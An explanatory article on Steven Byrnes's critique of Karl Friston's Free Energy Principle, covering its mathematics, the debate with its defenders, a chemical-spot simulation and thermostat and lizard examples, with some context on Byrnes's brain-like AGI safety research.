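# Steven Byrnes's critique of the Free Energy Principle as a basis for AGI safety

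## The Free Energy Principle and why Byrnes wrote about it

The Free Energy Principle (FEP) is a mathematical account of living things, and of brains in particular, that the British neuroscientist Karl Friston has been developing since the mid-2000s. Friston claims that one can describe any system that keeps itself intact, from a bacterium to a person, as minimising a quantity called variational free energy. He and his colleagues have used this idea to propose explanations of perception, movement, attention, learning and how life is possible.

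On 2 March 2023 Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, published *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* on the forum LessWrong. He argues that the principle is true by definition of anything that holds itself together, so nothing specific about how a brain works can follow from it. When people do use it to explain something, he thinks ordinary ideas such as feedback control and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error which actions bring more reward) explain the same thing more easily.

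The post is about understanding brains and hardly mentions AI safety. Its link to safety comes from Byrnes's other research and from readers who recommended the FEP in the comments as a foundation for safer AI.

### Surprise and free energy

The mathematics starts with a generative model, which is a probability model of how the hidden state of the world, *s*, produces what an observer receives, *o*. The model gives a probability p(o, s) to every combination of the two.

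The surprise of an observation is −ln p(o), the negative logarithm of its probability under the model. An observation that has probability 1 under the model has zero surprise, and an improbable one has a large surprise, whether or not anybody feels surprised. Eli Sennesh, then a doctoral student in a laboratory allied with Friston's branch of neuroscience, stressed this dependence on the model in a comment under Scott Alexander's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy* (2018). Sennesh warned that the whole theory fails if "surprise" is taken to mean how rare a sensation actually is.

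After seeing *o*, an ideal Bayesian reasoner would adopt the posterior p(s|o), the probability of each hidden state given the observation. Working that out means summing over every possible hidden state, which is hopeless once there are many of them. Statisticians get round the problem by picking, from some family of simple distributions, the belief q(s) that lies closest to the posterior. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL, which is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Of course, nobody can compute the distance to a posterior they don't have. Variational free energy is the way out:

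F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)] = KL(q(s) || p(s|o)) − ln p(o)

Here E_q is the average over hidden states, weighted by the belief q. The first expression uses only the belief and the model, both of which the reasoner has. The second shows why F is worth minimising. Its last term, the surprise, doesn't depend on q, so any change to q that lowers F must bring q closer to the posterior. Because KL is never negative, F is never smaller than the surprise.

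A room with a noisy temperature sensor illustrates the formula. The room is warm or cold with probability 0.5 each. The sensor reads "high" with probability 0.8 if the room is warm and 0.2 if it is cold. Under this model, a "high" reading has probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so its surprise is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. Given that reading, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the room is warm at 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Three possible beliefs about the room score as follows.

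| Belief q(warm) | KL to the posterior | Surprise | Free energy F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.223 | 0.693 | 0.916 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.99 | 0.181 | 0.693 | 0.874 |

F is lowest when the observer holds the exact Bayesian belief, and it then equals the surprise. F is higher if the observer ignores the reading or trusts it too much.

None of this is specific to brains. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *The lure of free energy* (2013), gives the same derivation and says the quantity is used in machine learning and statistics to approximate sums that can't be done exactly. Machine-learning researchers usually flip the sign and maximise the result, which they call the "evidence lower bound". *Derivation of the Variational Bayes Equations* (2019) traces Friston's equations back through Beal (2003) and Hinton and van Camp to the physicist Richard Feynman. Friston's contribution was to apply the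 quantity to everything that stays alive.

### From a formula to a principle about living things

Living things stay within a tiny part of the range of conditions they could physically be in. A person who gets cold, for example, shivers, puts on more clothes or turns up the heating. In Schwarz's reconstruction, Friston starts from facts like this and treats how often creatures of a given kind are in each condition as a probability distribution. The conditions they stay in are then the probable ones, which by definition have low surprise, so staying alive amounts to keeping surprise low. Free energy is never less than surprise, so a creature that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprise low. Friston wrote in 2010 that any self-organising system at equilibrium with its environment "must minimize its free energy".

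That requires some way of saying where the creature ends and the environment begins. Friston uses a Markov blanket, a set of boundary variables which, once known, make the inside and the outside statistically independent. For a cell, the obvious candidate is the membrane. Someone who knew the complete state of the membrane would learn nothing further about the surrounding fluid by looking at the cell's interior. With *i* for internal states, *e* for external states and *b* for the blanket, the condition is

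p(i, e | b) = p(i | b) p(e | b)

Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. The internal states still correlate with the external states, but only through the blanket. Friston interprets that correlation as a belief, in which the internal states encode a distribution q over the external ones. This q is used in the formula for F.

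Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) call the resulting toolkit Bayesian mechanics. Its equations relate the motion of a physical system to the changing beliefs its internal states encode. The paper describes the FEP itself as "a mathematical statement (or indeed a physical principle)" and offers it as a way of modelling physical things in general. In this technical sense, a system has beliefs if its internal states vary with its surroundings in the right way, whether or not it thinks.

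So far the story is mostly about perception. Active inference extends it to behaviour: the agent acts to make its observations match the ones it is modelled as expecting. Goals enter as a prior preference, a probability distribution p̃(o) over future observations. An agent that "wants" a warm room is one whose distribution gives high readings a high probability. To choose between plans, the agent minimises expected free energy, G, which for a plan π one can write in a common form as

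G(π) = KL(q(o|π) || p̃(o)) + E_q(s|π)[H(p(o|s))]

The first term measures how much the observations the agent expects under the plan differ from the preferred ones. The second term, where H is entropy (a measure of uncertainty), is large when the plan leads to states in which observations are hard to predict.

In the room example, suppose the agent's prior preference gives "high" a probability of 0.9. Switching on a heater will certainly make the room warm, and doing nothing will certainly leave it cold. With the heater on, the sensor will read "high" 80 per cent of the time, which is close to the preference, and G is 0.044 + 0.500 = 0.545 after rounding. With the heater off, it will read "high" only 20 per cent of the time, and G is 1.363 + 0.500 = 1.863. The agent switches on the heater because that gives the lower G.

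The calculation uses the distribution p̃ in place of a reward. The uncertainty term made no difference here because the sensor is equally unreliable in both states. It matters when one plan would give the agent a clearer view than another. In an interview that Alexander quotes, Friston gives the example of a person who walks into a dark room and turns on the light.

### Three claims that people run together

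Much of the argument over Byrnes's post depends on which claim is under discussion. A neuroscientist may propose that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, interprets sensory input by approximate Bayesian inference. This hypothesis is about one part of the brain and could turn out to be false. It also doesn't specify how the cortex approximates Bayesian inference. Schwarz points out that a brain might do so by random sampling, without ever running a free-energy algorithm.

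The FEP covers anything that maintains itself, with or without a cortex, and its defenders present it as mathematics. Discovering that the cortex works some other way therefore wouldn't refute it.

Active inference is a theory of how agents choose. It assumes that an agent has beliefs about the future and picks its plans by expected free energy, and the FEP supplies neither assumption. An engineer could build a robot that works this way even if no animal does. Papers in the field often call active inference a corollary of the FEP, but Roman Leventov, who defended active inference against Byrnes at length, came to regard it as inspired by the FEP rather than derived from it.

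Friston has added to the confusion. In a 2018 interview, quoted by a reader under Schwarz's post, he said that he and his colleagues had started calling the FEP itself "active inference", partly because it sounded "slightly less pretentious for non-mathematicians".

Readers had complained for years before Byrnes did that the Free Energy Principle was hard to understand. Schwarz wrote in 2013 that Friston "isn't very good at explaining what exactly the theory says" and offered his own version only as a best guess. Alexander found that people used "free energy" in several distinct senses, and he repeated a story about fifteen brain-imaging researchers at Columbia who spent an hour and a half on Friston's 2010 paper without understanding it.

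### Byrnes and brain-like AGI

Byrnes has a physics PhD from Berkeley and worked as a physicist in academia and industry before turning to AI safety, according to the Foresight Institute's page *Steven Byrnes*. He began blogging about AI safety as a hobby in 2019 and is now a research fellow at Astera. He describes his focus as "brain algorithms".

Byrnes worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can work things out and get things done as broadly as people can. *My AGI safety research*, a review of his work in 2025, describes the scenario he has had in mind since he started. In this scenario, human intelligence comes mainly from one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex. He thinks this algorithm is different from large language models and more powerful. Nobody yet knows how it works, but someday somebody will either reverse-engineer it or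 reinvent something like it. He calls the result "brain-like AGI" and studies it as a danger to prepare for.

Byrnes's answer to what such a machine would want rests on a division of the brain that Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises as a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns during life. The steering subsystem lies deep in the brain, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and evolution has fixed much of what it does. It supplies the reward signals that make pain bad, and food good when an animal is hungry. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, which announces a revision of the fifteen-part series he first published in 2022, Byrnes traces every human desire, including compassion and the love of justice, directly or indirectly to those signals.

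Programmers who build a brain-like AGI will have to write its reward function, and Byrnes says nobody knows what to put in it. He expects the wrong choice to produce a machine "callously indifferent to human welfare". Nor will good behaviour appear by itself. He gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that learns from reward and would make random moves forever if its reward were fixed at zero. Byrnes therefore spent 2024 studying how the brain might generate drives such as compassion and norm-following. *My AGI safety research* recounts that in 2025 he tried to turn the results into methods for AI.

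Byrnes's programme depends on its neuroscience, and he has said that if the neuroscience is wrong, readers should throw out the rest of the series too. He has to know which parts of the brain learn, which signals teach them and where the rewards come from, because a programmer would copy or change those things. The Free Energy Principle describes perception, desire and the control of the heartbeat with one equation, and at least on its face it doesn't offer that detail. It also blurs the line between learning what is true and having a reason to want something, which is where Byrnes locates the safety problem.

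### What the post accepts and what it attacks

*Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* opens with a list of things Byrnes likes. He agrees that the cortex, working with the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain), holds a generative model that predicts sensations and updates when its predictions are wrong. For example, someone who expects a falling ball to bounce, and sees it land without bouncing, will expect something different next time. Machine-learning researchers call this self-supervised learning, and Byrnes notes that people with no attachment to Friston, such as Yann LeCun and Jeff Hawkins, also accept it.

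He also agrees that perception resembles Bayesian inference, at least loosely. In one optical illusion, people see a blue-tinted disc on a background that is actually uniformly white, because their model settles on a disc. The model also includes a person's own actions, so someone about to stand up predicts that their head will move and their chair will shift. Byrnes has no objection if a researcher studying the cortex ends up with a term labelled "variational free energy" in the calculations.

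Byrnes objects to the FEP as "a grand unified theory of the whole brain", including even the brainstem circuit that regulates heart rate. *A preposterous principle?*, which compares the FEP with the theory of evolution, describes a more modest version in which the brain tests hypotheses for some purposes, such as seeing, and uses other mechanisms for the rest. This is an old idea that has appeared many times in philosophy and vision science, and Byrnes's own view is close to it.

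Byrnes has revised the post several times, and in May 2023 he added a note on his sources. They were mainly five books (Andy Clark's *Surfing Uncertainty*, Jakob Hohwy's *The Predictive Mind*, Anil Seth's *Being You*, Mark Solms's *The Hidden Spring* and Lisa Feldman Barrett's *How Emotions Are Made*), along with blog posts and some papers, including some of Friston's. He also thanked Sennesh and another researcher, Beren Millidge, for "patiently trying (and perhaps failing)" to explain the FEP to him. The books are mostly for general readers, and all of them came out before Friston and his colleagues reformulated the principle in 2022 in terms of a system's path through time. Leventov complained that judging the FEP on older work may be unfair to it. That is a reasonable complaint about claims that depend on the technical details, but Byrnes's main argument, that the principle is true by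 definition, depends on them less than most.

In December 2024, Byrnes added an eighth argument to his original seven, on the difference between wanting something and expecting it. In June 2026, after his exchange with Leventov, he made a thought experiment about a lizard more precise by specifying which learning algorithm its brain runs. He also defined an explicit prediction as a signal that is produced now to approximate a later signal and is corrected when the two differ.

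## Whether a principle that fits every living thing can explain brains

Byrnes's main argument starts from a point that defenders of the FEP accept. In *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* he calls it "an unfalsifiable tautology", a statement that no observation could count against, and cites Friston as agreeing. The FEP follows mathematically from a premise that Byrnes gives roughly as "it's a thing with homeostasis and bodily integrity", where homeostasis means holding conditions such as temperature within bounds. Anything that follows from the FEP must then also follow from that premise, and can be derived without mentioning free energy. Byrnes concludes that he is entitled never to think about the FEP, and that the only question left is whether doing so helps.

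Byrnes doesn't consider it a fault that the FEP is a tautology, since every proved theorem is one, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Some academic critics are harsher. The preprint *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* calls the FEP "fundamentally unscientific", partly because it can't be falsified. Taken alone, that objection would also apply to calculus. The preprint also objects that the FEP is taken for an account of mechanisms but describes none, which is closer to Byrnes's own criticism.

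### Noether's theorem or trivia

Byrnes distinguishes tautologies that are hard to avoid from pointless mathematical trivia that comes up only when someone chooses to mention it. His example of the first kind is Noether's theorem, which says that every symmetry in the laws of physics has a corresponding conserved quantity. For example, because the laws are the same in every direction, a molecule floating alone in space keeps its angular momentum. A physicist could prove this without using the theorem, but the proof would look much like the proof of the theorem itself.

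Byrnes considers the FEP trivial. He has yet to see "any concrete algorithmic claim about the brain" that wasn't easier to discuss without it. For instance, the idea that the cortex predicts its input and learns from its errors predates the FEP. Byrnes is reporting his own experience, and one good counterexample would refute his claim. Leventov proposed the DishBrain experiment, which connected neurons in a dish to the video game Pong, as a counterexample.

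Defenders of the FEP prefer to compare it with the principle of least action. In physics, an object follows the path that minimises its action, a total computed along the path from a formula called the Lagrangian. A physicist can presumably find a Lagrangian to fit any motion, so no experiment can refute the principle. Millidge, in *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), invents an equally irrefutable rival, the "Principle of Prime Action", under which the action is always a prime number. Least action is still plainly better, because its Lagrangians tend to be simple, whereas Millidge suspects that the prime-number ones would be messy. He suggests scoring principles with the Solomonoff prior, which gives less weight to hypotheses that take a longer computer program to state, so an irrefutable principle could still score very badly.

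Millidge gives no such score for the FEP. He also judges principles by what they lead to, and on that measure the FEP compares poorly with least action. Least action unified classical mechanics, carried over into quantum physics and helped physicists find Noether's theorem. In 2020 Millidge thought it was probably too early to say whether the FEP had produced much outside its own literature. Byrnes, who lists Millidge among the FEP's proponents, uses a similar test.

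Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reject the demand that the FEP be falsifiable. They regard it as a mathematical structure with no empirical content, so trying to falsify it would be like trying to falsify calculus. Only the models that scientists build with it can be falsified. They also argue that the FEP is the best possible tool of its kind because it is mathematically equivalent to maximum entropy, an established method for picking the probability distribution that assumes least beyond what the modeller already knows.

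None of this conflicts with Byrnes's argument, and some of it supports him. If the two methods are equivalent, a scientist can use maximum entropy instead of the FEP. Ramstead and colleagues answer that only the FEP version describes a system from its own point of view and includes its actions. But they also say that the specific model a scientist plugs in "does most of the heavy lifting". So when such a model of a brain region succeeds, its success is mostly due to its assumptions about that region.

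A commenter under Byrnes's post applied his argument to Hamiltonian mechanics, which expresses the laws of motion in terms of energy, positions and momenta. The commenter argued that it is also almost a tautology, covers both atoms and stars, and is often less intuitive than picturing particles moving through ordinary space. Byrnes replied that Hamiltonian mechanics passes the Noether test, because someone who refused to learn it would still run into nearly every part of it while doing quantum mechanics or working out which quantities a system conserves. But he said nobody would accept "As a consequence of Hamiltonian mechanics, stars burn hydrogen", since Hamiltonian mechanics applies to everything and burning hydrogen is a further fact about stars. He objects in the same way to the claim that an agent learns a model of its environment in order to minimise free energy.

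### An organism that never learns

To show what is wrong with that sentence, Byrnes imagines a very simple organism that evolved in a perfectly uniform environment. It has nothing to learn, so it never evolves machinery for learning. It still keeps itself intact, so the FEP applies to it. The organism is unrealistic, but as long as it is possible, the FEP can't imply that living things learn about their surroundings. Whenever somebody says the FEP implies that organisms do X, Byrnes recommends trying to think of a toy system that holds itself together without doing X.

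Leventov objected that under the FEP even rocks "learn", since a rock's temperature amounts to an inference about the temperature outside. This saves the claim by making the word "learn" meaningless. Ramstead and colleagues acknowledge that, on one reading of the FEP, anything coupled to another thing holds a model of it in a "very trivial sense". Anyone who wants to know how a brain stores a memory means something else by learning, and the toy organism shows that nothing about that kind of learning follows from the FEP.

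A similar gap separates the FEP from active inference, which adds its own assumptions about foresight and planning. In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023), Leventov largely agrees with the critics on this point, explaining that even in the newer mathematics, a system's beliefs concern only what the outside world is doing at the same time. In a 2022 paper, Friston and his co-authors connect the two by saying that expected free energy "furnishes the most likely 'direction of travel'". Leventov finds that step unconvincing and accuses much of the literature of concealing the gap.

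Leventov still thinks the extra assumptions are no more arbitrary than those of reinforcement learning. Even if he is right, they need support from evidence about actual agents, as reinforcement learning's assumptions do. Byrnes also asked for an example of something that keeps itself intact but is *not* an active-inference agent. He had expected a room with a thermostat and a heater to be such an example, but Leventov counted even that as an agent. If everything that keeps itself intact is an active-inference agent, the added assumptions don't rule any of those things out.

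### Do real systems meet the conditions?

All of this assumes that the FEP is true of everything alive. One reader of Byrnes's post, who had spent some time on the primary sources, wasn't sure it was a theorem at all. The reader had looked for a statement and proof of the FEP like those textbooks give for Noether's theorem, and had found mostly verbal formulations.

Millidge set out the conditions a system had to meet under the version of the FEP current in 2020. Its rate of change must depend only on its present state, plus a simple kind of random noise. It must have reached a steady state, in which the probabilities of its possible states no longer change. Those probabilities must also have the independence structure of a Markov blanket. Taken literally, the steady-state condition excludes every animal, because animals age and die. Physicists get good answers by treating planets as points,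 and perhaps the FEP also works for systems that only approximately meet its conditions, but Millidge said nobody knew.

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), Biehl, Pollock and Kanai identified mathematical problems in the original formulation of the FEP and traced their effects on related results. They also found that newer versions differed from the original in ways nobody had acknowledged, so two people who invoke the FEP may be relying on different mathematics.

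Friston has argued that Markov blankets arise wherever the parts of a system affect only their neighbours. Pearson, in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (2026), cites a 2022 paper co-written by Millidge, which found that blankets are not the norm even in simple linear systems. Pearson then tested the idea on a somewhat more lifelike system. In his simulation, an activator chemical makes more of itself by consuming a food chemical. The activator gathers into spots that grow, divide, compete for food and die.

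For each spot, Pearson recorded the average activator level in its core, the average level in a ring just outside, and the net flow of both chemicals across the boundary. If the flow is a Markov blanket, an observer who knows it should learn nothing more about the ring by looking at the core. Pearson estimated how much more the observer would learn, measured in nats, a unit of information. Zero nats would mean that the core and the ring are independent once the flow is known. Pearson used 96,315 observations of spots from 500 snapshots of one long run.

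| What the observer already knows | What the core reveals about the ring (nats) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 | |
| Flow across the boundary | 0.130 | up 73% |
| Chemical concentrations at the boundary | 0.061 | down 19% |

Knowing the flow made the dependence between the inside and the outside stronger, because flow depends on the difference between the two sides. If you know that the difference is 3 and then find that the inside is at 5, you know that the outside is at 2, even if the two levels were unrelated to begin with. Knowing the concentrations at the boundary removed some of the dependence, but most of it remained.

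A thick band of the surrounding chemicals, about one spot-radius wide, did work as a blanket. In this version of the test, the core shared 0.173 nats of information with the region beyond the boundary given the flow alone, and at most 0.005 nats given the band as well. But when Pearson drew circles of the same size in the gaps between spots, an even thinner band was enough. A blanket of this kind is a property of chemicals that spread by diffusion, so it doesn't distinguish the spots from the gaps.

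Pearson doesn't claim that the spots have no blanket of any kind. Friston's construction assumes random noise, which the simulation lacks, and the test covers only single instants. The second limitation matters more, because the 2022 reformulation of the FEP concerns whole histories. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, explain why the conditions for a blanket are easier to meet for histories. If the inside and the outside affect each other only through the boundary, and the noise in each part is independent, then the two are independent given the boundary's complete history. Pearson's result doesn't apply to this kind of blanket, but the claim that a blanket exists again comes close to being true by definition.

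Pearson also fitted a generative model to the spots and computed their variational free energy. Averaged over 689 divisions, the free energy rose as a spot approached division and dropped when the spot split. A much cruder measure, the difference between a spot's profile and the average profile, gave nearly the same curve (the correlation was 0.934). Neither this measure nor the equations governing the chemicals involve beliefs. One chemical system can't settle anything about brains, but this one clearly illustrates Byrnes's complaint, because the free-energy description works but a simpler one works about as well.

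### Beck's defence: a definition of "agent"

In the comments, Jeff Beck, who works in neurobiology at Duke University, told Byrnes that he embraces the tautology, because definitions are tautologies and he thinks the field is looking for a good one. The goal is to define a "thing" mathematically, in a way that fits known physics, and then build precise notions of belief and agency from that definition. He gives set theory as a precedent. Mathematicians once thought it obvious that any property defines a set, until they tried to formalize set theory and found that this leads to contradictions. Everyday talk of beliefs could contain similar hidden contradictions.

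Beck considers reinforcement learning a poor source of definitions. A reinforcement-learning agent's behaviour depends on both its beliefs and its rewards, so when a model of the agent predicts the wrong behaviour, an observer can't tell whether the model got the beliefs or the rewards wrong. The FEP instead defines a type of agent by the statistics of its boundary, meaning its inputs and outputs.

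Byrnes answered that he thinks of reinforcement learning as a family of algorithms and doesn't need it to define anything. If he understands a robot's algorithm well enough, he can say what the robot will do and why, whether or not anyone has defined what it "believes". He said he would still be interested in a definition that makes him an agent and excludes rocks and flames. He would first try to restate it without the FEP. If that proved impossible or hopelessly convoluted, he would count that as "the first good reason to talk about FEP".

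Beck and Ramstead made some progress towards a definition of things in 2025, but did not produce that one. They acknowledge that having a Markov blanket is far too easy a test, since at any instant every microscopic element of a system has one. They "step outside of the logic of the FEP itself" to choose among the blankets, adding a principle of parsimony under which the best division into objects is the one that gives the simplest description of how the whole system moves. Their algorithm applies this principle to simulations and labels each element as object, boundary or environment. In a simulation of a cell-like cluster of particles, it assigned the membrane and the nucleus to different objects. In a simulation of a burning fuse, it usually identified the flame as the object, with a boundary at the front and back of the burning zone.

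Beck and Ramstead count the flame as a success because critics had said that Markov blankets couldn't handle anything whose matter keeps changing. Byrnes wanted a definition of "agent" that excludes flames. Their paper separates objects from their surroundings and classifies them by how they behave at the boundary, but it has no test for which are agents. It also relies on parsimony for much of this sorting, and scientists already used parsimony before the FEP.

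### Bacteria, brains and the laws of physics

Byrnes's second argument is that the FEP applies equally to bacteria and people. He lists things he would like to understand about the brain, including curiosity, borderline personality disorder and the signals that one area of cortex sends to the midbrain. Bacteria have nothing much like any of these, so a principle that covers both bacteria and people seems an odd starting point for explaining them.

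A commenter pointed out that the laws of physics also apply to both bacteria and humans. Byrnes admitted that his line had been "a bit of a cheap shot" but defended the point behind it. He argued that the laws of physics are an extremely strong constraint, because they determine what happens next from a given starting state. Homeostasis is a weak one, since an organism can stay alive whether or not it explores its surroundings or turns on the light in a dark room. Another reader argued that the laws of physics rule out teleportation and energy from nothing for any organism, while the FEP without further assumptions seems compatible with anything a living creature might do.

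Generality alone is therefore no objection. A reader observed in the comments that evolution must also happen wherever there are replicators and environmental pressure, and that it too covers bacteria and brains. This is a fair reply to the claim that a near-tautology must be useless. But evolution easily passes Byrnes's Noether test, since antibiotic resistance is hard to explain without it. Leventov values the FEP for its generality, as a common vocabulary for classifying narrower theories, and thinks this is especially useful when nobody knows what design a future AI will have. This defence differs from one that promises to explain the brain, because a vocabulary can be useful without explaining anything.

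### Shoulders and kidneys

Byrnes doubts that the brain needs a unifying theory. He is happy to know that the shoulder has a ball-and-socket joint and that the kidney filters blood, without needing a single theory to explain both. He feels the same about the cerebellum and the superior colliculus (a midbrain structure), which he thinks do different calculations in different ways for different reasons.

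One commenter, who mostly agreed with Byrnes about the FEP, thought this went too far because the shoulder and the kidney are both made of cells, depend on DNA, and are products of evolution. The commenter wrote that real unifying theories exist and are precious, which is a reason to be hard on fake ones. The commenter is right about the body, but the point does little to support the FEP. Doctors learn much about kidneys from cell biology that they would otherwise miss, and Byrnes has yet to see the FEP offer that kind of help with any part of the brain.

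Leventov objected that people want to predict what a whole brain or a whole AI system will do. Someone who studies the parts separately and then predicts the whole has combined them somehow, which amounts to using a unifying theory in their head. Leventov would rather have that theory written down so that others can test and simulate it.

Byrnes replied that he doesn't object to studying how parts work together. If a system has seven connected components, he wants a model with seven components and an account of how they interact. He also accepts simpler models if their users say where they are misleading, but he rarely saw active-inference researchers do that. Leventov responded that active inference, for example, handles decisions under cognitive dissonance badly and probably explains little about memory. Byrnes welcomed this and said it arguably put Leventov outside the group the post was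 criticising.

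## Three test cases: a thermostat, a lizard and neurons in a dish

Byrnes says ordinary ideas explain things more easily than the FEP does. We can check this by explaining the same thing both ways. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, he uses a thermostat and an imaginary lizard, which are simple enough for everyone to agree on how they work. Leventov's counterexample, the DishBrain experiment, is a harder case because nobody knows exactly what its neurons were doing.

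### The thermostat quiz

Byrnes's thermostat is the old-fashioned kind, a very simple feedback controller with a metal coil that moves as the temperature changes. When the room gets too cold, the coil closes a switch and the heater comes on.

Active inference gives the thermostat a prior preference instead, for example a bell curve over room temperatures centred on 20 degrees. If the curve has variance σ², a reading of T degrees has a surprise of (T − 20)²/2σ² plus a constant. Surprise grows as the temperature moves away from 20, and running the heater in a cold room reduces it. On this description, the thermostat "predicts" a room at 20 degrees and makes the prediction come true.

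Byrnes asks four questions about thermostats: what happens if the switch is a bit sticky, if two thermostats control one heater through an AND gate, if they control it through an OR gate, and if the heater can turn on only once an hour. He bets that people who think in terms of feedback control will find all four easy, while people who think in terms of active inference will have a very hard time.

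| Set-up | What the heater does | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Sticky switch, on at 19 and off at 21 | Runs for 1 hour, rests for 2 | Swings between 19 and 21 |
| Thermostats set at 19 and 21, joined by AND | Runs when both call for heat, so below 19 | Stays near 19 |
| Thermostats set at 19 and 21, joined by OR | Runs when either calls for heat, so below 21 | Stays near 21 |
| Thermostat set at 20, heater can start once an hour | Runs for 20 minutes, rests for 40 | Swings between 19.33 and 20 |

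Only the last row requires algebra. If the room is *d* degrees below 20 when the heater starts, it takes *d*/2 hours to reach 20, and the thermostat switches the heater off. The room cools for the remaining 1 − *d*/2 hours, so it is 1 − *d*/2 degrees below 20 at the next start. The shortfall settles where *d* = 1 − *d*/2, which gives *d* = 2/3.

These answers are harder to reach from the bell curve. With the sticky switch, the heater is on at 20 degrees if the room is warming and off if it is cooling, and a preference about temperature alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. For the two thermostats, the obvious method of multiplying a curve centred on 19 by an equally wide one centred on 21 gives a curve centred on 20, which is wrong for both gates. An agent that planned ahead to stay near 20 would let the once-an-hour heater overshoot, so that the room swung between 19.67 and 20.33, but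 the real thermostat doesn't plan ahead. A modeller can repair the description each time, but only after working out what the switch does, which already answers the question.

The active-inference mathematics isn't wrong, though. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*, derived a standard industrial controller from it, and theirs is probably the paper Byrnes links to on the subject. A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller computes its output *u* from the error *e*, the gap between the target and the reading:

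u = k_P e + k_I ∫e dt + k_D de/dt

The three terms of a PID controller respond to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. The review *Predictive Coding* (2021) explains that this control law follows from free-energy minimisation when the generative model is linear and includes the first and second rates of change. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021) shows that, in a limiting case, an active-inference robot controller becomes a PI controller, which has no derivative term.

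According to the review, the result is useful in practice because the active-inference description makes it easy to see the assumptions hidden in a PID controller and how an engineer could add knowledge of how the system behaves. But the derivation needs a linear model, and sticky switches, logic gates and lockouts aren't linear, so it wouldn't help much with the quiz. Byrnes adds that he once designed an unusually complicated control system without having heard of active inference, and that none of the many engineers he worked with ever mentioned it. This is weaker evidence than the quiz, since they may never have come across it.

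Leventov objected in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* that control theory becomes very incomplete when applied to brains and trained neural networks rather than engineered devices. Byrnes answered that he wasn't proposing control theory as a theory of the brain. He wants to call some brain circuits feedback controllers because they literally are, such as one that uses the hormone leptin to regulate body fat.

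Byrnes then asked about a bare thermostat and heater. Leventov conceded that the active-inference description would be unhelpful there, but denied that it would be incorrect. He said that active inference generalises feedback control in the way that "semigroup" generalises "group". A semigroup is a set with an operation, such as addition, that gives the same result however you bracket the terms. A group is a semigroup that also has a neutral element, such as zero, and a way to undo every operation. The analogy is a good one, but it rather supports Byrnes, because someone who knows only that the integers form a semigroup under addition doesn't yet know that subtraction works.

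Leventov also corrected the description of a thermostat as predicting a constant temperature. In his view, it prefers a distribution of temperatures and acts to make the actual distribution match. For the sticky switch, that distribution would be flat between 19 and 21, but you have to watch the room or solve the quiz to find that out. A timer that ran the heater for one hour in every three could produce the same distribution, at least until conditions changed, for example because someone opened a window.

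### Explicit and implicit prediction

Calling what a thermostat does "prediction" also stretches the word. Byrnes compares the thermostat with a supercomputer that forecasts the weather. Suppose the forecast and the thermostat setting are both 20 degrees, but the temperature turns out to be 17 both outside and in the room. The forecasters adjust their model to make the next forecast more accurate, while the thermostat turns on the heater and stays set to 20. Byrnes calls the forecast an explicit prediction and the thermostat's setting an implicit one, which in his view is not a prediction at all in the everyday sense.

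Leventov complained that the post didn't define either term. He guessed that Byrnes might be referring to a long-running dispute over whether minds represent the world internally or engage with it through action, and called the argument "bad philosophy". The complaint was a little unfair, because the 2023 text did describe a prediction in the normal sense as a signal optimised to approximate a later signal. But that description left a loophole, since one can also make the two signals match by interfering with the later one.

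The June 2026 revision closes the loophole by requiring that a mismatch lead to a change in the model. "Cheating" doesn't count as prediction, as when a forecaster heats the thermometer until it agrees with the forecast. Byrnes is alluding to a scandal on the betting site Polymarket that involved a hairdryer.

Applying this definition requires checking what changes after a mismatch, not settling what a representation is. The definition also covers mixed devices, such as a thermostat that learns how fast the house warms up and starts the heater early, which has an explicit prediction inside a feedback loop. Byrnes worries that people who call everything prediction will forget that the cortex, unlike a thermostat, can build a detailed model and consult it when planning.

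### A lizard that runs PPO

The lizard moves between warm and cool spots to keep its body temperature T near a set point T*. In the June 2026 version, its reward is −(T − T*)². If the set point is 35 degrees, a body temperature of 30 gives a reward of −25, and 34 gives −1. Byrnes stipulates that the lizard's brain literally runs PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning (RL) algorithm. PPO tries actions and makes those that led to more reward than expected more likely, while limiting how far behaviour can change in a single update.

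Byrnes knows this is unrealistic. He spelled it out because Leventov had misread the original example, which supposed only that the brain ran "an RL algorithm". Leventov replied that imposing RL on the lizard was no more justified than imposing active inference, and that scientists should find out which predicts its behaviour better. That would be right for a real lizard, but Byrnes answered that he wasn't imposing RL, because it was part of the example. He asked Leventov to imagine finding every line of the textbook algorithm in the wiring, including a group of 10,000 neurons that computes a KL divergence. Leventov admitted that he had mentally skipped the stipulation, and agreed that describing the mechanism is more precise.

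The stipulation makes the argument very hard to dispute, but also narrower. The lizard example shows that someone who knows the mechanism loses information by saying the lizard "predicts" a constant temperature, but it can't show that animals use RL.

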